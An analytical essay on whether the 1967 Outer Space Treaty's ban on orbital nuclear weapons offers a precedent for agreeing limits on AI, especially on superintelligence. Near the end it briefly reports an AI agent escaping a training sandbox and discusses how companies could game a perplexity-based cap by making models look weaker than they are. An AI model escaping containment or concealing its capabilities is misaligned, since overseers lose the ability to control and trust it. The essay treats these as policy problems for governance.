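# The Outer Space Treaty as a model for agreeing limits on AI in advance

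## What did the Outer Space Treaty ban, and why did rivals agree to it?

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty sets the basic rules for what states may do in space. Article IV bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and states signed it before any had put such a weapon there. Some writers on AI take this as proof that rivals can agree early to prohibit a dangerous technology, or can agree that it belongs to everyone. The strength of the precedent depends on what the signatories gave up and why.

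### From "peaceful purposes" to the test ban

The first step towards the treaty came in 1955, when the United States announced that it would launch a satellite and presented the launch as science, part of a worldwide research programme called the International Geophysical Year. The Soviet Union announced its own satellite within days, in the same terms. Blount (2026), in *The Continued Entanglement*, a research note on nuclear weapons and space law, treats the American framing as a form of arms policy. Washington had failed to bring nuclear weapons under international control, partly because Moscow would not accept inspectors on its soil, so it tried to shape the rules for the rockets that might carry them. For the sake of appearances, President Eisenhower's administration also chose to wait for a civilian launch. Four days after Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, reached orbit in October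 1957, the senior Pentagon official Donald Quarles told Eisenhower that the Army could probably have launched a satellite a year or more earlier.

After Sputnik, the phrase "peaceful purposes" appeared in the 1958 law that created NASA and in UN General Assembly resolutions. People briefly read it as "non-military", but soon took it to mean something like "non-aggressive", which allowed spy satellites.

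Meanwhile both militaries were exploding nuclear bombs in space. The historian Stephen Buono (2025), in *The Cosmic Bomb*, counts five American tests from 1958 to 1962 and four Soviet ones in 1961 and 1962. The American physicists wanted to know whether a blast could fill the space around the Earth with enough radiation to disable incoming missiles. The Soviet tests were for a planned missile defence around Moscow. The largest test, the American Starfish Prime of July 1962, released 1.4 megatons about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. It put out streetlights in Hawaii and left a belt of radiation that crippled satellites, including Soviet and British ones. Buono counts at least six crippled satellites, while Porteous (2025), in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*, counts eight of the 24 then in orbit.

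President Kennedy, who had made reaching the Moon a priority, asked his officials which of the remaining tests they could drop. He also saw that complaining to the Russians about electrons in orbit would do little good if the United States then added more.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Talks had stalled for years over the American demand for inspections. The three governments avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests and banning explosions only where each side trusted its own instruments to detect the other's violations. This stopped the tests, but it was still legal to put a nuclear warhead in orbit as long as it didn't explode.

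### The 1963 resolution

Eisenhower had proposed a ban on nuclear weapons in space in 1960, on condition that the United Nations could verify it. In the spring of 1962 Canada surprised the Americans by proposing a ban that would not have to wait for general disarmament. Kennedy set up a committee of the State Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to work out a position. It advised him to oppose the Canadian plan because it had no inspections. But inspections were also a risk, since foreigners near American spacecraft might learn about the spy satellites, which were managed by an agency whose existence was secret.

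Accounts differ on what Kennedy did next. Porteous says he rejected his officials' unanimous advice, while Buono says he was ready to accept it but first asked whether they had considered a ban that each side would police by its own national means, watching the other from outside its territory. Raymond Garthoff, the State Department official who was the committee's executive secretary, replied that nobody had fully assessed that option. Kennedy ordered a study, and in October 1962 he chose the ban without inspections despite the objections of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

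The first approach to Moscow failed. On 17 October 1962, as the Cuban Missile Crisis was beginning, Soviet officials answered that a ban on orbital bombs would have to include the removal of American bases in Europe and Asia. Moscow was more receptive by September 1963, when the Soviet diplomat Igor Usachev told Garthoff privately that his government had been "very wary" of inspection demands. Garthoff said that the United States would not insist on any, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, soon proposed a ban in public. Porteous gives Garthoff's personal initiative much of the credit. Buono puts more weight on fear after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the momentum of the test ban, and the Soviet Union's growing use of its own spy satellites, which led it to stop campaigning against American ones.

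The result was General Assembly Resolution 1884 of October 1963. It called on states not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, install them on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other way. The resolution was not legally binding.

### What the 1967 treaty contains

The prospect of astronauts landing on the Moon led governments to turn the resolution into a treaty. In early 1966 a Soviet probe made the first soft landing there, and American officials worried that astronauts might arrive, and governments claim territory, before any binding rule existed. President Johnson proposed a treaty that May, and the two superpowers submitted drafts in June. The chief American negotiator later recalled that the drafts already agreed on about 80 percent, since both borrowed heavily from earlier UN resolutions and the 1959 treaty on Antarctica. *A Celestial Magna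 Carta* (Buono, 2025) describes hard bargaining over visits to bases on the Moon and access to satellite-tracking stations on Earth. The ban on orbital bombs was no longer in dispute. The General Assembly approved the text unanimously in December 1966, and governments began signing on 27 January 1967. The US Senate consented by 88 votes to none, and the treaty took effect on 10 October.

*Outer Space Treaty*, a summary by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes two rules in Article IV. Parties may not place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or anywhere else in space. On the Moon and other celestial bodies, they also may not build military bases, test weapons of any kind or hold military manoeuvres.

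In orbit, then, Article IV is a placement ban: a rule on where states may put something, which leaves them free to build it and own it. It leaves a good deal alone:

- States may build as many warheads as they like, and rockets able to lift them.
- They may send nuclear missiles through space. An intercontinental missile climbs roughly 600 to 1,200 miles on its way to the target.
- They may put conventional weapons in orbit.

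US officials soon disagreed about what the missile exception covered. Two days before the signing, the Soviet Union made the first fully successful launch of its fractional orbital bombardment system, a rocket designed to carry a warhead part of the way round the Earth and then slow it so that it fell on a target. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, said the system did not violate the treaty because it did not complete an orbit. Some officials at NASA and the State Department thought it was a clear violation. The White House held that Article IV did not cover weapons that would carry warheads only in wartime, and its view prevailed.

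The treaty is usually read as allowing conventional weapons in space, and statements from 1966 and 1967 support that reading. India's delegation called the omission of conventional weapons "disastrous" during the negotiations, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told senators that the United States would need anti-satellite research because such weapons remained lawful. *Outer Space Treaty May Ban Strike Weapons*, a letter to the editor in Arms Control Today, disagreed, arguing that the treaty may already forbid stationing any strike weapons, including lasers, in low orbit.

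Three other articles matter for the comparison with AI. Article I makes the exploration and use of space the "province of all mankind", open to every state and carried out for the benefit of all countries. Brazil had pressed for the language on benefit to move from the preamble into the body of the treaty, but nobody defined whether it required sharing data, technology or income. "Province of all mankind" is also a weaker phrase than the "common heritage of mankind" in the later Moon Agreement.

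Article II forbids any state to appropriate space or a celestial body by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". States still defend this rule. When Colombia ratified the treaty in 2024, it claimed a segment of the geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation. The Dutch Treaty Database entry *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States* lists formal objections to the claim from ten governments, including the United States and Russia.

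Article VI makes states responsible for what their private companies do in space. In April 2026, Canada's delegate explained at the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* that the "appropriate" state must authorise a company's activities and keep supervising them. It has become harder to tell which state that is, now that a single firm may run parts of one mission from several countries.

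The treaty has 118 parties. The Secure World Foundation (2025), which studies space policy, counted 116, and Latvia and Malaysia joined during 2025.

### Why the superpowers agreed

One explanation is that both governments feared weapons in orbit. A warhead already overhead would give its target so little warning that defence would be nearly impossible. Blount argues that the first country to deploy such weapons would also have had a reason to strike before its rival could do the same. Both governments could see that bombs in orbit would have encouraged attack, whereas missiles on the ground discouraged it.

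The other explanation is that the superpowers gave up something neither much wanted. Missiles on land or in submarines could do almost everything orbital bombs could, and do it better. The historian Walter McDougall called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a means of keeping weapons out of space.

American records offer plenty of support for the second view. In 1955 the National Security Council judged that satellites would always be a poor choice for attacking targets on Earth. In 1962 an intelligence estimate put the near-term military value of a Soviet orbital weapon at "minimal", and Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, said publicly that stationing bombs in orbit was "just not a rational military strategy". The most telling evidence comes from the 1967 Senate hearings, where Cyrus Vance, speaking for the administration, conceded that the Soviet Union could hide a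 small number of nuclear weapons in orbit but said that so few would pose no significant threat. A government can accept a ban without inspections in orbit when the other side would gain so little by cheating.

But the Joint Chiefs warned in 1962 that orbital systems might soon compete with missiles on land and at sea, and that a ban would let the Soviet Union develop one in secret "with no fear of being overtaken by the United States". Kennedy took the risk seriously enough to give top priority to an anti-satellite programme in August 1963, weeks before the deal. Based on what officials knew at the time, the United States gave up little by agreeing to the ban, though some of them expected orbital weapons to become more useful.

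The evidence that fear led the rivals to agree is patchier. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned of a "grim game" in which each new space weapon would provoke a countermeasure, and each countermeasure another weapon, until deterrence became impossible to predict. The agency's argument was about general instability and cost, more than about warning time or an incentive to strike first. Blount makes the strike-first argument as a matter of strategic logic, but cites no document from the negotiations to support it. Some strategists at the time argued the opposite. Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of arms control, thought that bombs in orbit might strengthen deterrence, because an attacker could never be reasonably sure of getting away with a surprise strike.

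The Soviet partial-orbit rocket counts against this explanation. It could fly as low as 125 miles up and approach over the South Pole, behind the American radars in Alaska, Greenland and England, sharply reducing the fifteen minutes of warning they normally gave. If warning time had been the main worry, Washington would have had good reason to insist on banning this weapon, yet it accepted it. The episode doesn't refute the explanation, because McNamara had other reasons not to be alarmed, since the rocket was inaccurate and a new radar was on its way.

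Low military value looks close to a necessary condition for the agreement, but it cannot have been sufficient. Orbital bombs had as little military value in October 1962, when Moscow rejected a ban, as in September 1963, when it proposed one. The change in between was political, and Buono identifies a motive that both explanations miss. American officials wanted the world to distinguish "military" satellites, which might watch and relay messages, from "aggressive" ones, which carried bombs. Banning the aggressive ones helped make the military ones respectable. Buono calls tacit Soviet acceptance of spy satellites the biggest prize of all. He also credits worldwide anger over Starfish Prime and a public that had come to believe space should be kept free of war. Both he and Porteous work mainly from American records, so Soviet motives are less certain.

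### In what sense the ban came early

A preemptive agreement rules out a weapon, capability or use before anyone has deployed it. Article IV was preemptive in a limited sense. Both superpowers already had nuclear warheads and had exploded some in space. They had the rockets too, and Gilpatric said in 1962 that there was little doubt that either side could put nuclear weapons in orbit. But neither had stationed a bomb there, so no air force had to scrap a system or retrain its crews, and neither rival had to trust that the other had done so. The letter in Arms Control Today calls this kind of treaty "nonarmament" and counts the Outer Space Treaty as the second multilateral one, after the Antarctic Treaty.

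Space lawyers had argued since the 1950s about how early to write such rules. One camp pointed to the atomic bomb, which governments had failed to put under international control in the 1940s, and concluded that law written after a technology arrives never catches up. The other wanted to "make haste slowly". Chester Ward, the Navy's chief lawyer, compared writing space law before Sputnik to drafting a highway code without knowing how cars perform. By the time diplomats settled the orbital ban in 1963, much of that objection no longer applied. They knew what a hydrogen bomb did and roughly what their rockets could lift, and they had seen from the Starfish Prime nuclear test what one explosion could do to everybody's satellites.

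## Who proposes the treaty as a model for AI, and what would they copy?

Few advocates of limits on AI cite the Outer Space Treaty. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at the AI company Google DeepMind, appears to be the only one who has argued at length for using it as a model. She would copy its idea that space belongs to everyone, rather than its ban on weapons. Campaigners for an early ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks, mostly use agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as their models.

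### Harding's argument

In *Lessons from history*, an essay for the Bennett Institute for Public Policy at Cambridge, Harding (2020) answers people in AI who doubted that governments could agree even on general principles. She argues that tension between the United States and China need not prevent an agreement on AI, because the superpowers agreed on the treaty in the middle of the Cold War, a time she considers at least as dangerous as 2020. She adds that with both space and AI, people expected a huge scientific advance, did not know when or how it would come, and worried about what could go wrong.

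She then turns to the text, which is short and leaves a lot out. Harding calls this "a feature and not a flaw", because governments that insisted on foreseeing everything would have ended up with no rules at all. Instead, governments had a framework in place before astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, and could build on it afterwards. Her last point is about leadership. She credits Kennedy's promise to reach the Moon within the decade with spurring the policy response. She sees similar leadership in the British government's inquiry into embryo research, led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, and in the Clinton administration's approach to governing the early internet.

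Her point about timing holds up well, since the prospect of a Moon landing led governments to turn the 1963 resolution into a treaty. Her point about tension is weaker, because Moscow rejected a ban on orbital bombs as the Cuban Missile Crisis began and proposed one only after the test ban. The crisis may have helped by frightening both sides, but they reached the agreement in one of the calmer stretches of the Cold War. Kennedy's leadership mattered too, though it was his willingness to do without inspections that made the 1963 deal possible, and that had little to do with his Moon programme.

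*Why the vagueness of the Outer Space Treaty was a strategically calculated move*, an essay in The Space Review, largely agrees with Harding that the drafters kept the treaty limited on purpose. But a treaty can also be vague because governments disagreed. For example, they accepted Brazil's language on sharing the benefits of space without defining what anyone had to share.

Harding admires the treaty for the "very simple concept" that the exploration and exploitation of space belonged to the world and not to any one nation or company. This goes further than the treaty, which makes space the "province of all mankind" and open to every state, but does not give the world ownership of what anybody finds there. Her wording is closer to the Moon Agreement's "common heritage of mankind". Her essay does not mention the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. An AI agreement on her model would presumably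 be a short statement of shared principles that governments could extend later.

A Quartz writer who reported on the essay in 2020 was attracted instead by the treaty's firm wording. Canada and France had tried in 2018 to set up an international body to regulate AI, but the United States had blocked it, and governments had settled for statements of principle. In one of these, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declared that AI should benefit people and the planet. The writer contrasted such "mushy" language with the treaty's flat prohibition of military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on celestial bodies. That prohibition comes from Article IV, the arms clause, so anyone who wants equally firm language has to copy that clause. The language Harding likes, about the benefit of all countries, is about as soft as the OECD's.

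In *AI Needs You* (2024), published four years after the essay, Harding draws lessons from the space race, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and the internet, and rejects the common comparison of AI with the atomic bomb. She praises Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson for balancing national defence against ideals of international cooperation, and argues that the United States now has another chance to lead.

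The space race is hard to separate from the bomb, though. The treaty's firmest rule for orbit concerns nuclear warheads, and the two governments settled it in the same year that they agreed to limit nuclear tests. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025), a review essay by a law professor at the National University of Singapore, reports that Harding sees the closest match to today's worries about AI in the biotechnology debates of the 1970s and 1980s, rather than in space. People then feared corporate influence and an unknown future, and argued about what it means to be human. Britain responded in part by licensing embryo research and banning experiments on embryos more than fourteen days after fertilisation. That limit is clear, but Britain set it in its own law and did not need a rival's consent.

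### The replies

Zia Khan, who led the Rockefeller Foundation's work on technology, told Quartz he was cautious partly because any fixed set of rules would be wrong in places or go out of date, and governments would have "no way to tweak them". He wanted a rule-making body alongside the first laws to adjust them as the world changed.

The treaty's later history gives him a good deal of support. The treaty has an amendment clause, but governments have never formally amended it. They negotiated new treaties instead, including a 1972 convention on liability for damage and a 1976 one on registering space objects. This is roughly what Harding meant by building on foundations, and it worked for a while. But the need for a standing forum remains. In December 2025, Sandler's *Governing Outer Space* was still proposing a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the treaty's members. Harding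 herself expects that the treaty will probably not last as a framework, because of space debris, military plans and cheap private launches. If the space treaty has aged this badly, an AI treaty would probably need revising much sooner.

Khan's other reason was that AI, unlike the rockets of the 1960s, was already everywhere, and businesses were using it to automate more and more of their work. He feared a repeat of climate change, where people had built their economies on oil before thinking hard about the consequences. This is a strong argument against an early agreement on AI in general, but a weaker one against a ban on superintelligence alone, which would cover a future system and not the software businesses already use.

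Chesterman is criticising the book, whose main argument is that ordinary citizens should have more say over AI. He thinks space is a curious example for that purpose, because private interests now drive space exploration and one man, Elon Musk, both dominates the American programme and is a leading figure in AI. Chesterman sees a similar shift of power in AI itself, where companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked in 2022. A treaty between governments may still be possible, but they would be negotiating limits on something that mostly belongs to companies, whereas in 1963 they owned the warheads and the rockets.

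He also disputes Harding's description of AI as "a blank sheet for global norms", like space in the middle of the twentieth century, saying that neither was ever blank. He is right about space, because the treaty's drafters had the Antarctic Treaty and earlier UN resolutions to copy from. The treaty was therefore less new than Harding suggests. That is also somewhat encouraging, because a binding agreement on AI could grow out of weaker statements in the same way.

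Finally, Chesterman finds a strong "great man of history" theme in Harding's book. The space story depends on three presidents, the IVF story on Warnock and Margaret Thatcher, and much of the internet story on Al Gore. If agreement needs such leaders, the precedent is not much help to a government without one. Harding concedes that the United States currently lacks the political will, and Chesterman, writing in May 2025, saw little hope of it from President Trump's second term. But the orbital ban depended less on presidents than Harding's account suggests, since it also owed a good deal to Canada's proposal and to Garthoff's private talk with a Soviet diplomat.

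### Copying the rule on responsibility

Article VI of the treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, so Harding is only partly right when she criticizes the treaty for not accounting for the abilities of private companies such as SpaceX and Blue Origin. She is right that the drafters did not expect companies to become so capable, and that they wrote no rules on buying and selling assets.

 

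Samuel White, a senior research fellow at the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law, would copy that decision. He sets out the idea in *Time to Treat Hackers Like Satellites* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute, a centre at the US military academy at West Point. Governments often tolerate criminal or patriotic hackers on their soil and disown them when the damage spreads. White would make each state responsible for harmful cyber operations launched from its territory, whoever carried them out, unless it had made real efforts to prevent them. He also admires Article VII, which makes a state that launches an object liable for the damage the object causes.

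White admits that the rules are less tidy in practice. Claims for damage on the ground or to aircraft don't require proof of fault, but claims over a collision in orbit may. He wants to focus on the territory hackers work from rather than on who they are, but someone would still have to identify that territory, and hackers can disguise it. This is less of a problem in space, where rocket launches are hard to hide and states register what they send up.

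He does not discuss AI. If the same rule applied to AI, it would make governments responsible for the companies they host and give them a reason to supervise those companies closely. It would not ban any capability in advance.

### What the campaigns for an early ban cite

Calls to ban superintelligent AI have multiplied, but they rely little on the space treaty. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that by September 2026 there were bills to ban it in both the United States and Britain. The international proposals draw mainly on nuclear history, the comparison that Harding rejects.

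In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, former British defence secretary Des Browne argues that Britain should prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition for a global ban. He does not cite the Outer Space Treaty or any other treaty by name. He compares AI instead to Trinity, the first atomic test, in 1945. Some scientists feared the test might ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. By contrast, he argues, leading AI scientists now say they know of no way to control systems more intelligent than people. The comparison supports his case for caution, but Trinity is not a precedent for an agreement.

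Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called for a prohibition in June 2026 in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Miotti (2026) cites nuclear non-proliferation and a "trust but verify" regime as precedents, and does not mention the space treaty. He argues that people once thought non-proliferation was unrealistic too, and that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. The comparison is loose, because non-proliferation limits which countries have the bomb, and fear of retaliation may explain much of the restraint among the countries that have it. Miotti repeated his call in Time magazine in September 2026, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

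The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) is broader, urging governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, or that people must never do with it. AFP's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) counted more than 200 prominent signatories at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates. The organisers do not endorse particular red lines, but their examples include giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and releasing uncontrolled systems for cyberattack. Some of these bans would be preemptive, but a ban on mass surveillance would not, because AI is already used for it.

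The call itself names no treaty. According to Blog Watch's *AI red lines*, the campaign points out that governments agreed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War. Harding opens with the same argument but uses different treaties. A background article supporting the call, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, takes nuclear power as its model. Regulators require proof that a plant is extremely unlikely to fail before anyone may run it, whether or not the operator yet knows how to build one that safe. Two signatories, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former director general of the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, cite nuclear weapons and infectious diseases in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026).

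The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty, with notes on the precedents for each article. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops large-scale AI training and some kinds of research, with extensive monitoring. The preamble and the central commitment follow the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

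Scher and colleagues recognise that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is an imperfect model, because governments wrote it to contain weapons that already existed. As an example of stopping a dangerous technology early, they cite the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which forbids countries to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently. They could also have cited Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, but did not. The laser protocol is still too weak for their purposes, because it does not stop anyone from building or testing such a weapon, and they want to prevent superintelligence from being created even by accident.

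The Outer Space Treaty appears twice in their notes, both times on a point of procedure. They observe that governments have supplemented it with new treaties rather than amending it, and suggest that an AI agreement could develop the same way. They also cite its requirement that a country give one year's notice before withdrawing. Their own draft requires twelve months' notice, the closest it comes to copying the space treaty.

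Other material from the same circle shows a similar preference. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the proposal, MIRI's Aaron Scher cites the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He cautions that these show only that similar things have been done "to some extent". *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same three kinds of weapons treaty as precedents for checking compliance.

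None of these campaigners explains why the space treaty plays so small a part. The most likely reason is that they want to stop anyone from building something and have inspectors check. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention both restrict what countries may make or acquire, and come with inspections. Article IV of the space treaty restricts only where countries may put their weapons, and Kennedy secured the orbital ban by giving up inspections.

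## Is AI enough like nuclear weapons in orbit?

An agreement to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons would be fairly similar to the 1967 ban. A ban on superintelligence would be much less similar, mainly because it would have to stop people from building something, whereas Article IV only stops governments from putting weapons in a particular place.

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, to explain why some succeeded in restraining governments and others failed. It attributes the difference to two factors, the desirability and feasibility of control. These factors are also a good basis for comparing AI with nuclear weapons in orbit.

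Desirability is how much governments want a limit. They weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which includes needless suffering, harm to civilians and the risk of setting off a war or an arms race. Military value counts most. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but governments have mostly given up chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones because they are so much more useful.

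Feasibility is whether the limit can last, and it depends on four things:

- The line between what is allowed and what is forbidden has to be clear. "No gas" is a good example.
- Governments must be able to comply. Old rules told submarines to surface and give warning before sinking merchant ships, which exposed them to fire from even lightly armed ones, and the rules collapsed in wartime.
- Each government needs some way to verify that the others are complying.
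- The fewer countries an agreement needs, the better its chances.

Scharre and Lamberth list the ban on weapons of mass destruction in space as "banned deployment" and "successful". They add that bans on weapons in new places, such as the Moon and Antarctica, have worked only where the limits were clear and weapons there had little military value. They judge success by whether governments held back, which somewhat overstates the space treaty's effect, since neither superpower much wanted bombs in orbit.

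Scharre and Lamberth think it is both easier and harder to limit a technology early. It is easier because no army depends on the weapon yet and no department is fighting to keep it. It is harder because nobody knows yet how useful or horrible the weapon will be, and governments often guess wrong about the details. In 1899 they banned poison gas fired in projectiles, so in the First World War Germany released it from canisters. Scharre and Lamberth therefore advise basing early bans on a weapon's purpose, as governments did in 1995 with blinding lasers.

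AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Pledging not to use AI in war would be like pledging not to industrialize in the late nineteenth century. But governments did restrict some products of industry, such as exploding bullets, so it is more useful to ask which uses of AI they could restrict.

### Two candidates compared with orbital bombs

The table applies all of these criteria except verification to nuclear weapons in orbit and to two things governments might put off-limits. The ratings for AI are judgements, and people will fill in the last column differently depending on how controllable they think superintelligence would be.

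| | Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1963–67 | AI control of nuclear launch | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low | Probably low | Enormous, if anyone could control it |
| Horribleness | High | High | Possibly extreme, but disputed |
| Clear line | Mostly | Clear for the launch order, blurred for the advice behind it | None agreed |
| Ability to comply | Easy | Fairly easy | Hard |
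| Countries needed | Two | Nine in the end | Two at first, probably more later |

Orbital bombs do well on almost every row. Ground-based missiles already did the same job better, and two governments owned all the warheads and rockets that mattered. They could comply simply by not putting bombs in orbit. The limit was also simple, although people still argued over whether the Soviet partial-orbit rocket broke it.

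Giving AI control of nuclear launch fits the comparison nearly as well. A machine could order a launch faster than a president, but this matters mostly to a government that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system in the 1980s for that situation, though by most accounts it left the last step to officers in a bunker. For other governments the gain is small, and a malfunction could start a nuclear war.

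The two leading AI powers have already taken a step in this direction. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States conceded little, because its 2022 review of nuclear policy already contained a statement on human control, as Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. The statement in Lima also left out Russia and the other six nuclear-armed countries. Like the 1963 UN resolution that led to the space treaty, it is narrow and non-binding.

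The comparison is weakest when it comes to drawing a line between human and AI control. Suppose an AI system tells a president that missiles are on the way and recommends a response, and the president has six minutes to decide. A human still gives the order, but it isn't obvious how much control that human has.

Military decisions in general are a much harder case. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement appeared in no written statement from the talks. An unwritten agreement could still last. Scharre and Lamberth find that legal status makes little difference to whether restraint lasts, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union held back on neutron bombs without any formal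 agreement. But the two sides need to know what they expect of each other, and "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike or only that an officer switches the system on. AI also has more military value here than in nuclear launch, because armies have a lot to gain from faster decisions.

Superintelligence is the kind of AI least like nuclear weapons in orbit. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks, could bring enormous advantages in intelligence gathering, strategy, cyberattack, drone control and weapons research. A superintelligent system would presumably bring greater advantages.

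All of this assumes that the owner of a superintelligence stays in control of it. The best reply from campaigners for a ban is that if its builder loses control, it has no military value to anybody, and governments would give up even less by banning it than they did by banning orbital bombs. So the rating depends on what governments believe about control. In the 1960s American officials could work out the value of an orbital bomb from what they knew about warheads and rockets. No government can do the same for superintelligence, and some will be tempted to assume that their own engineers would keep control of it.

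Complying would also be harder, because governments would have to restrain private companies, which might break the limits by accident. Lamberth and Scharre warn that rules people can break unintentionally rarely last. Britain and Germany both held back from bombing cities at the start of the Second World War, until German bombers strayed off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and both countries soon abandoned their restraint.

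The number of countries that would need to agree is less discouraging. At first, an agreement between the United States and China could achieve much of what is needed, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few firms, notably TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. But better methods reduce the computing needed for the same ability. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing needed to reach a given score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If anything similar happens with superintelligence, an agreement will need more members every year.

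### A ban on building, not on placing

The two cases differ most in what an agreement would forbid. Article IV bans only placement, which was enough because much of the danger of an orbital bomb came from its position.

The equivalent rule for superintelligence would let companies build it as long as they didn't release it. But the harm that campaigners fear could come before release, while a company is training the system, testing it or using it for its own research. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The escape was nothing like a catastrophe, but a rule about release would not have covered it.

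A ban on superintelligence therefore has to limit development, which few early bans have done. Lamberth and Scharre list the early bans they think succeeded: blinding lasers, biological weapons, the use of the environment as a weapon, nuclear weapons on the seabed and in space, and military bases in Antarctica and on the Moon. Nearly all of these restrict where governments may put something or how they may use it. Only the ban on biological weapons covers development, and it is a poor precedent, because both superpowers had made such weapons before they agreed to it and the Soviet Union secretly kept making them afterwards.

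By contrast, an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear launch would be a placement ban. Governments could build whatever AI they liked, as long as they kept it out of nuclear launch systems. This is the closest equivalent in AI to Article IV, but it would do nothing to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

### Where would the line go?

A ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is easy to understand, but a ban on "superintelligence" doesn't specify which training runs a company must not start. The most concrete suggestion so far came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), who proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

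A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss on each token in a text is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave that token. The model's loss is the average of this over a long text, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that average. A perplexity of 4 means the model's average uncertainty equals that of choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid companies to train models below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

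A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, adopted the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, alongside other evaluations. They proposed a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, rather than a ban. Developers could pass each limit after showing that they had adequate safeguards. As Constantin notes, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

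Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls the measure an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The measure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to write code or solve scientific problems. A limit on perplexity would push companies to get more out of that second stage, and they could also look for better ways to train models.

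The evidence supports him on the second stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of overall capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier of downloadable models (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at best roughly halve the speed of progress.

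Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game the measure. A very capable model that never produces the letter Z would give a probability of zero to any text containing one, so its loss would be infinite and it would look useless by this measure. That trick would be obvious, but a company could find subtler ways to make a model look worse than it is. A company might also have honest reasons to change how it trains models, and then even an auditor could struggle to tell whether it had cheated.

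Larsen and colleagues still support the idea, provided that an outside body applies it, because they expect auditors to notice the worst abuses and improve the rule. That seems reasonable for slowing companies down. But a treaty limit based on perplexity would have the same flaw as the 1899 rule on gas, because it would cover one route to the danger and leave another open. Banning by purpose, as with blinding lasers, wouldn't help much either, since the same training run can produce a better office assistant and a step towards superintelligence.

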